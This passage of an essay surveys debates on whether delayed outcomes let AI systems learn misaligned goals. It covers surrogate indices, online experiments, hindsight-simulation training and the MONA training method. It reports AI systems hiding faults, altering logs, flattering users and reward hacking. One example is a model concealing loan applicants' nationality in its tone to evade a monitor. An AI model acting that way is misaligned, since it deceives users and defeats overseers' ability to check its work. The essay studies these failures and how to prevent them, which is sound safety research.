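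Suppose developers train an adviser on ratings that users give a day after each conversation, and it also earns excellent ratings when users wait a year. The adviser has generalised to a longer delay, but the one-year ratings don't show whether it did so by giving good advice or by giving advice that people remain pleased with. Christiano argued more generally that developers can't simply compare training methods and keep the one that generalises well, because good and bad generalisation both look good for a long time.

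Ngo's most useful reply was that people measure AI systems in two ways. Developers need so much feedback for training that each piece has to take few resources to produce. The checks people make on a finished system can use thousands of times more. He imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. A system that has never trained on these checks has had no practice at gaming them, so they should remain a fairly reliable guide to whether it does what people want.

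Christiano expected the two kinds of measurement to converge, because developers want their systems to do well on the later checks and will design the training to achieve this. He thought they could collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. He also noted that training on tasks lasting from one second to one month spans about six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years adds only about one more. In his view, the feedback that is easy to collect and the checks that take more effort are basically the same kind of thing, while what people really want is different and they can barely define it.

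Ngo replied that selection over years is weak because it is slow. People design most things by reasoning and running quick tests, and rarely by waiting a year to see which version did best. He also argued that a system early in training is bad at deceiving people. It constantly receives instructions and may not even have a concept of reward, so he expected its basic motivation to form around what people want. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people label and evaluate their answers.

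Neither Ngo nor Christiano had experiments to settle the matter, but they ended closer together than they began. Ngo became much more sympathetic to the argument once he understood that it wasn't about narrow systems working by trial and error, and he no longer fully endorsed his original criticism. He still thought the argument depended too much on an unexplained idea of which lessons are natural for a system to learn. Christiano accepted that his essay had not really explored the question. He was willing to defend a lower bound of 25% or 50%, and an upper bound of 50% or 75%, on the chance that developers get a good generalisation if they really try.

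Ngo's distinction implies that an expensive later check is most informative while developers keep it out of training. People in Christiano's 2021 story made their later checks less informative by training their systems on those checks too.

### Keeping long-run decisions for people

Even if systems learn the wrong goals, people might not need to give them control over long-run plans. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare two companies, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and the other with an AI chief executive and no people. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any.

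On this view, a goal is short-term if people can judge the finished product on its own merits. A bridge design counts as short-term even though the bridge must stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. An AI adviser can tell the chief executive to sell a product at a loss and explain that this should increase market share, and she can then check whether it does. But an AI chief executive might pursue a strategy with no short explanation and no measurable progress, and the board would have to trust it blindly.

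Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models clearly beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage disappears over longer periods because the atmosphere is chaotic. They think economies and politics behave similarly. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to score at the very top if information-processing ability decided who succeeds at long-run leadership.

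They also argue that long tasks are harder to learn when the reward comes only at the end. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 0.6% of the time. Almost every attempt at the longer task then ends without a reward to learn from. In chess, a system can make up for this by replaying a position many times, which isn't possible with a decade of running a company.

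Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Barak and Edelman wrote, so the difficulty of training over many steps has been less restrictive than this calculation suggests. Their remark that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and simple settings is also out of date, since developers now use it widely for mathematics and programming. But a task's length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is different from the delay before anyone can judge the result. A program that would take an engineer two weeks to write may take a minute to test, so it is still a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense. Success at longer programming tasks therefore doesn't show that AI has an advantage in choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. Showing that would require evidence from decisions whose results arrive years later, and such evidence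 accumulates slowly for people and AI systems alike.

In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that short, well-defined decisions will probably suit AI best, and that relying on work people can check could postpone the most serious dangers. He didn't accept the Swedish evidence, arguing that companies choose their leaders imperfectly, that leadership depends on many abilities besides the one the army tested, and that experience matters a great deal.

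Christiano's main objection was that short-term work can produce the problem too. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write software, and judges the results by running the software and reading users' reactions in the first hour. This selects for good software, but also for software that hides faults, alters logs or manipulates users' reports. The company discovers some of this months later and trains the system not to do it. As in the 2021 story, the system may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would eventually discover. It would then have a long-term goal, although the company only wanted help with short-term tasks. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the methods of the time.

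A commenter objected that businesses would have to ignore a danger that was hurting them, and that AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, or some of the damage would show and alarm people. The commenter compared a misaligned AI system to a dishonest employee or careless accounting, which companies already spend money to prevent because much of the harm falls on them. Another commenter expected most of the harm to fall on society, as with climate change, so that a company would use whatever quick method stopped the visible accounting fraud without finding out why the system had committed it, much as people overuse antibiotics.

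This disagreement suggests which failures ordinary institutions are likely to correct. A company has a strong reason to fix an AI system that loses its money or crashes its website. It has much less reason to fix one that leaves customers satisfied but slightly worse informed, because the customers don't complain and the company loses nothing. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt a real solution if it was fairly easy. If there was no such solution, he expected strong pressure to keep removing only the failures people could see.

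### Slow adoption and time to correct mistakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the broadest recent case for ordinary institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology changes fast. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and restricting what a system may access.

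If they are right about the pace, people will have far longer to correct mistakes than the people in Christiano's 2021 story had. A hospital that introduces an AI system over ten years can compare wards, hear from patients and reverse a bad decision.

The pace of adoption differs between uses, however. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, while a company can switch millions of chatbot users to a new model in a day. Slow institutions therefore protect people less from bad advice from a chatbot than from a bad diagnostic system.

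Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can check the forecasts against the results, but to test the claim about persuasion on Bob, they would first need to know which vote was in his interest.

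## The view that early measurements can predict long-run outcomes

A government that wants to know whether smaller classes raise adult earnings could run an experiment and wait until the pupils are forty, but it would teach another generation before it knew the answer. Medical researchers face a similar delay with treatments meant to prolong life, and statisticians have spent decades developing ways to use an early measurement in place of the late outcome. If these methods work well enough, the gap Christiano describes is partly a technical problem. People could improve the early measurement and then optimise something much closer to the outcome they want.

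### Prentice's condition

Statisticians call an early measurement a *surrogate* when they use it to estimate an effect on a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers often measure tumour size because most patients survive the first months of a trial on either treatment, so a difference in deaths would take years to appear.

A surrogate has to do more than rise and fall with the outcome. A falling temperature usually means that a patient with an infection is recovering, but a cold bath also lowers the temperature and leaves the infection as it was. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice stated what a good surrogate would need. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must tell you nothing more about the outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then

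P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Temperature fails this test when the treatment is a cold bath. Of two patients at 37 degrees, the one who has just had a cold bath is more likely to still be ill.

The condition is demanding because the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. A smaller class may raise test scores and also teach children to work with others, and employers may pay for both. Test scores would then capture only part of the benefit.

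### The surrogate index

Several early measurements together can capture more of an effect than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them using two sets of data. In the experiment, researchers know which children had a small class and how they did on early tests, but not what happened to them later. In a set of older records, they know the early test results and the later outcome, but not who had a small class. They use the older records to learn how early results relate to the later outcome, and then fill in a predicted outcome for every child in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

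μ(*s*, *x*) = the average of *Y* in the older records among people with early results *s* and background *x*

The estimated long-run effect is the average index among treated children minus the average among untreated children, provided that chance decided who was treated.

In the simplest case, the prediction only requires multiplication and addition. Suppose a smaller class raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. The older records, rather than instinct, determine how much weight each subject gets. In those records, each maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

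The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: in the experiment, people who received the treatment did not differ from the others in ways that affect the results, once researchers allow for recorded background.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds for the early measurements taken together.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early measurements and background have the same prospects in the experiment as in the older records.

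Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness, but nothing in the design guarantees surrogacy or comparability. Athey and colleagues prove that these two assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets. Neither dataset includes both the treatment and the long-run outcome, so researchers can't check whether the treatment affects that outcome other than through the surrogate.

Comparability can also fail through Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. The advertiser learned the link from informative advertisements, which people clicked because they wanted the product. A clickbait advertisement then gets more clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, and Athey and colleagues suggest that using several tests could similarly reduce teaching to the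 test. Extra measures help when someone has found a way to raise one number, but they help less against an AI system trained to raise the predicted outcome itself, because that system would search for ways to raise every number in the index.

### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in California tested Greater Avenues to Independence, a programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 formed a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

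Athey and colleagues then set aside the later Riverside results and used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to later employment. They compared the surrogate index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. The table gives both estimates, and the correct figure is 6.4 percentage points.

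| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the effect on employment was large at first and then faded. A naive estimate, which assumes that the effect seen in the first six quarters would last, was more than 80% too high. The surrogate index used the same six quarters and came within 0.3 points of the true effect. It was similarly accurate for earnings, where the true effect was $249 a quarter, the index gave $239 and the naive estimate was $327. With only one quarter of data, however, the index was less accurate for employment than the naive estimate.

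Because nine years had passed, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held well but comparability did not, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people in the other counties with the same early record. The gap was about one percentage point. If it was similar for people inside and outside the programme, it would largely cancel when researchers compare the two groups, which may be why the estimate was still sound.

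The result depends mostly on the assumptions. If researchers drop surrogacy and keep the rest, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. If they drop comparability instead, the range runs from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Both ranges include losses and gains, so California could not have determined from the data alone whether the programme helped.

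Athey and colleagues accept that people may doubt surrogacy in any single case. They propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that a new job-training scheme could use an index that worked for earlier ones. This is a sensible way to accumulate evidence about job training, but it requires many similar programmes and a wait of about nine years for each new entry. It therefore suits welfare policy better than it suits a technology that changes every few months.

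### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

Suppose a new drug raises a surrogate by 2 units, and in past records each unit was associated with 0.5 units of benefit to the patient. The predicted benefit is 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit. But the drug also harms patients by a separate route that leaves the surrogate unchanged, and this reduces their benefit by 1.5 units. The true effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the drug leaves patients worse off. A larger trial that measured only the surrogate would estimate the 2-unit rise more precisely but still miss the harm, so researchers would be more confident in the wrong prediction.

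Something similar happened with heart drugs. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. In a preliminary phase, its patients had each taken one of the drugs and had fewer extra beats as a result. Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

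The surrogate misled doctors because the drugs did something else to the heart. A surrogate can fail in this way as easily when the effect is ten months away as when it is ten years away. The trial could expose the error because deaths are easy to count, and because its organisers were willing to give half the patients a placebo when many doctors believed that the drugs saved lives.

Even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, the surrogate can mislead if something hidden influences both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this problem for online services. People with a lot of free time watch more videos this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions next year, so past data exaggerates how much watching helps retain subscribers. If a company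 adds a feature that gets people to watch more, the index will therefore overestimate the feature's effect on future subscriptions. In the worst case, early engagement rises while later retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) starts from the same three assumptions and modifies the method to handle hidden causes of this kind.

### Two months at Netflix

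Online companies are unusually well placed to test surrogates because they can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a service and count what those users do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

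Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested the method on 200 past Netflix experiments, which covered 1,098 altered versions of the algorithms that choose what to show each member. They used a model to predict the average result over 63 days from the first 14 days of each experiment. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

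That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have been right for the roughly 79% of versions that had no statistically significant effect at 63 days. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days of data used to make the prediction. If Netflix had launched every version with a clear benefit, the early prediction would have identified 65% of the versions that qualified on the 63-day result. Of the versions that the prediction identified, 79% also qualified on the 63-day result.

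But the early prediction never favoured a version that did clear harm by day 63. A company that tests for two weeks can also run up to four times as many experiments as one that tests for two months, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need only about 53% more to make up for the good versions it missed. The surrogate is well worth using for a company that wants to improve its service over the next two months.

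*Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* reports a success over a longer period, in a study of which *Boston Globe* subscribers should receive a discount. The outcome was revenue per subscriber over 18 months. After the first month, the surrogate index's estimate of the effect was indistinguishable from the true 18-month figure. Choosing subscribers only by their short-run revenue, over one to six months, did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

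### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Two months may be too short to see users change their habits. If Google shows more advertisements beside its search results, revenue rises at once. But users who clicked on several useless advertisements may learn to ignore them, and then Google earns less from their later searches. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, call this learned habit ads blindness.

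To separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of seeing more advertisements, Hohnhold and colleagues showed two groups of users different advertisements for weeks and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned. People became more willing to click when the advertisements they had already seen were relevant and led to good pages, and less willing when they were not. Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that uses the quality of the advertisements, which Google can measure within days, to predict the long-run effect of a change.

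Experiments on mobile phones in 2013 and similar studies led Google to halve the number of advertisements it showed with mobile searches. The company found that its short-run proxy was misleading and replaced it with a better one, as Ngo would expect of a company that competes for users over many years.

Hohnhold and colleagues define the long run as the point at which users have finished adapting to a change. They estimated the long-run effect from experiments that lasted weeks or months, and in the mobile experiments the effect was still growing after many weeks. The American music service Pandora ran a similar experiment for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Several statistical methods for estimating the long-run effect from ordinary records, without using the experiment, gave biased answers and sometimes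 got the direction of the effect wrong.

### When the direction reverses

Sigerson and colleagues base their account on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run, although its size often changes. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, for example, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories.

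In three exceptions, the early effect later reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube began to recommend fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users who kept the old recommendations. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

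Reversals therefore seem to be rare overall but more common when a change affects the quality of what people see. This supports part of Christiano's argument. A system that learned from Facebook's one-month results would have removed the quality filters, because clickbait gets clicks. The same cases also count against his argument, since the companies eventually found the reversals by running longer experiments.

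Nobody knows how common reversals are. Companies usually end an experiment if its early results are very bad, so most of the long-run evidence concerns changes that looked acceptable at the start. Engineers may also keep altering the product while a long experiment runs.

One participant gave an example of how Goodhart's law can spoil a surrogate. Suppose activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 well. Participants expected a surrogate to work well only for the kinds of changes used to test it. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, although even a few can show whether a surrogate is reliable.

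The outcomes in these studies are things like revenue, viewing and return visits, so even a perfect surrogate for them would not show whether users are better off.

### Rating a chatbot after the consequences

A company that changes a chatbot faces the same kind of delay, since users rate a conversation before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to bring the consequences into training with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). Raters usually have to guess how well the chatbot's advice will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence the guess. With RLHS, they see a simulation of what happens next before they rate the advice.

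Most of Liang and colleagues' experiments take place in an imaginary shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and can choose from three televisions or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each one, while the customer has to ask. They trained two small chatbots, built on Meta's Llama models, with 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings, so no people took part in the training. For the usual method, the rater compared two conversations without seeing how the purchase turned out. For the hindsight method, it also saw whether the television met the customer's requirement.

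They scored each purchase separately from the ratings. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable television scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable one scored the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable model cost $400 would score 0.8.

Under the usual method, ratings rose steadily during training while the customers' actual scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

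Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the two kinds of chatbot. Straight after deciding, people rated both almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the usual method and 3.69 for hindsight. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The average fell to 2.65 for the usual method and barely changed for hindsight, at 3.71. The usual method also had a lower average purchase score (−0.16, against 0.43 for hindsight) and a higher regret rate (64%, against 23%). Researchers could not have told from the immediate ratings which chatbot misled people.

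The method also has a theoretical advantage. The simulator can produce the consequences without access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by making the customer too hopeful. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. That removes one incentive to deceive, but the chatbot may still learn the simulator's mistakes. If one brand never breaks down in the simulation but does in reality, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand.

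The consequence in this experiment was also a fact fixed before the conversation began. The simulator could look up whether the television had 8K resolution. To help Bob in the same way, a simulator would have to work out what four years under Alice would be like, and Bob would be rating a prediction that nobody can check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

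Even accurate measurements of outcomes would not settle how an AI adviser should behave. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to judge advice by its results, such as whether a business plan produces a business, instead of by whether the user liked it. But they point out that this could reward useful lies. Patients who overestimate a treatment may take it more regularly and recover more often, so a system that learned only from recoveries would learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. They would therefore treat honesty as a limit that no improvement in results could justify crossing.

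### How far ahead people and AI systems can forecast

Surrogate indexes and simulated consequences are both forecasts, so they depend on how far ahead anyone can predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", volunteers who were reliably better than others. Most of the questions in those tournaments had an answer within about a year.

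How well people can predict an outcome depends on the kind of outcome as well as how far off it is. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. A weapons programme takes years and needs particular resources and motives, so a specialist may be able to predict one. Long-range judgement can therefore have some value when the process is slow and well understood.

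AI systems have improved quickly at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, runs ForecastBench, a test of how well language models predict future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Giving 80% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. By extending the trend in a straight line, it estimated that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has continued, the best AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones on questions of this kind.

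That would be a real advance for people making decisions about the coming year, but it wouldn't show how well AI systems can forecast decades ahead. ForecastBench began in 2024, so nobody can yet have compared its forecasts with events more than about two years later. Researchers also can't easily create a longer record by asking a model to forecast from the year 2000, because its training data covers what happened afterwards.

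### From months to decades

A method of predicting outcomes from early measurements can look almost perfect over two months and still be poor over twenty years. Suppose the link between an early measurement and the outcome has a 5% chance of breaking in any year, perhaps because a law changes or people learn to game the measure. The link then has a more than 99% chance of lasting two months, but only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of lasting twenty years. Someone who tested the method in a hundred two-month trials would probably see it fail at most once.

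People could estimate the yearly risk by watching many such links for a long time, but powerful AI may change that risk. The experience of Californian job seekers in the 1990s helps predict outcomes in the 2000s only if employers still want roughly the same things. If AI systems take over much of the work, people with the same early employment record will have different prospects from those earlier job seekers, so comparability will fail even if the original study was perfect.

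Long-range forecasts also provide few independent tests, since someone who forecasts twenty years ahead might see only two rounds of results in a career. Asking a thousand questions at once helps less than it seems to, because one war or financial crisis could decide many of the answers.

People can check a long forecast along the way. If a school policy is supposed to raise earnings in twenty years, it should probably raise graduation within ten, and a government can reconsider if it doesn't. Each intermediate result is another surrogate, so it needs its own evidence that it leads to the final outcome. This approach works best for policies that many places try at different times, because the oldest cases can show which early signs were reliable.

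An election offers much less to learn from. An AI forecaster could predict for Bob what national income would be if Alice wins and what it would be if her opponent wins. After the election, people can check only the forecast for the winner, but Bob's choice depends on the difference between the two forecasts.

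## The view that overseers should judge the plan before its results are known

An overseer who can't wait for the result of an action, or predict it reliably from an early measurement, can still examine the reasons for taking it. A planning officer approves a bridge from its drawings and calculations before anyone drives across it. Under *process-based oversight* of AI, people similarly reward or approve a system according to whether its plan and reasoning look sound, before they know the results. Under *outcome-based oversight*, they judge it by the measured results of its actions.

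### Two ways to judge an engineer's code

Christiano compares the two approaches using his example of an AI system that writes a company's software. A manager can judge the code by how it performs in its first hour of use, or she can read it, have the system explain its decisions, and judge both before the code is used.

Overseers who judge a plan before its results are known give up useful evidence. A quick trial could show that code that looks sensible fails when ten thousand customers log in at once. Christiano thinks running an engineer's code becomes more important as the engineer gets better and the manager becomes less able to judge the decisions behind it. A company that relied only on explanations would therefore lose the most with its most capable systems.

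Judging code by the first hour also rewards code that hides its faults, for example by deleting error reports. A manager who reads the code and finds the line that deletes them can reject it at once, without knowing what damage the missing reports would have concealed. Unless researchers find a way to make judging plans in advance competitive, Christiano still expects companies to rely on results in many cases, because this makes their systems work better.

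Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the general case for process-based oversight in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They argued that it lets people use AI for tasks that have no outcomes to train on, such as forecasting decades ahead or making policy. Process-based oversight also gives a system no outcome measure to game. People already judge some plans this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched one before.

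The method depends on breaking a long task into short ones that people can check separately. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with weak methods or very different patients, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step in an afternoon, even if the effects on health take years to appear. An adviser could treat Bob's question similarly by listing Alice's main promises, finding places that have tried each policy, and asking how closely those places resemble his own.

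However, the engineers understood the telescope's parts largely because people had seen the results of testing them or similar parts. Judging a plan therefore relies on knowledge from earlier outcomes, and works best where there is plenty of that knowledge. Bob's adviser may find several cities that tried Alice's housing policy, but probably no country that tried her whole programme.

Ought also expected strong pressure against process-based systems. Once people can measure a final result, they can almost always improve it by training the whole system on it, and the separate steps may then stop making sense on their own. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured ones. A commenter on the essay doubted that developers would keep a system understandable if training it on outcomes worked better. Developers have since trained models extensively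 on final answers in mathematics and programming, which supports that doubt, at least where answers are easy to check.

As a compromise, a company could have people approve several business plans that look about equally good, and then choose the one with the highest predicted long-run profit. The prediction would have some influence, but the company would never choose a plan that people had rejected.

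### Training a system on its next step only

*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), turns process-based oversight into a training method. The method aims to prevent *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on a training or test measure in ways its designers did not intend. The paper concentrates on hacks that take at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later one. An overseer may find each step harmless and miss what the steps achieve together.

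Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

| Method | What training tries to maximise at step *i* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … |
| MONA | *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ |

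Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for the current step, and the other *r* terms are the rewards the system can expect at later steps. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval. A system trained with MONA can still take actions whose benefits come much later, but it learns them because the overseer expected them to help.

Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program is the share of those tests the program passes. If the tests are thorough, the system earns 0.9 for them and 0.6 for the program. If they are very easy, it still earns 0.9 for them, because each one is correct, but it earns 1 for the program. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so the system learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing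 step earns 0.9 either way, so the system has no reason to make the tests easier.

This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick, but the approval has to be sensible. If the overseer gave easy tests 0.95 because they looked neater, MONA would teach the system to write them too.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment closely resembles this example. A language model wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. The model trained with MONA had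 a lower score but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

In the second experiment, a model had to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

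Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA was unaffected. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the nationality in its tone. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the model to hide it.

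The third experiment was a simple game on a grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then sees the box and ends the game. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. An agent that optimised only its next step didn't learn this trick, while agents that optimised further ahead did. The approval came from a strategy that already solved the task properly, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent could still get good results without the trick, but it had to optimise over more steps.

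MONA's benefit disappears if the approval depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the loan model finish each decision and basing approval of the rewritten application on the result. The model went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its tone. This counts against relying on simulated consequences, as Liang and colleagues did to make their shopping chatbot more truthful. A simulation can expose a false claim about a television, but over several steps it can also reward a system for setting up a result that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have overseers judge actions in advance and use other methods to catch individual misleading answers.

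Overseers could get help with their predictions, for example from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the hack, relying on the market's prediction.

### Good plans that an overseer can't recognise

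In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

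Ordinary reinforcement learning worked well for AlphaGo because winning the game was exactly what its developers wanted. When the score is only a proxy for what developers want, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Suppose a company rejects ten strange plans. Eight would each have gained it $1 million, and two would each have lost it $10 million, so it gives up $8 million to avoid losing $20 million. If the two bad plans would have lost only $1 million each, accepting all ten would have been better. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because those systems could not yet do enough damage to justify the loss in performance.

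An overseer can also ask a system to explain a strange plan. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this, but warn that it makes reward hacking within a single step more likely, because the system can win approval by improving the explanation instead of the plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that overseers don't need to be able to invent good plans themselves. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. If she can recognise a good next step, then an AI system that cares only about her immediate approval can still get her to that goal. If the system can talk her into approving bad steps, she gets plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith distinguishes this failure from one in which the plans are designed to help an AI system take over.

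That distinction matters for Part II of Christiano's essay, which is about AI systems that seek power. It helps less with Part I, which describes a society full of plans that look good but don't work. To prevent that outcome, overseers need some way to tell good plans from merely persuasive ones.

### Two persuaders and a judge

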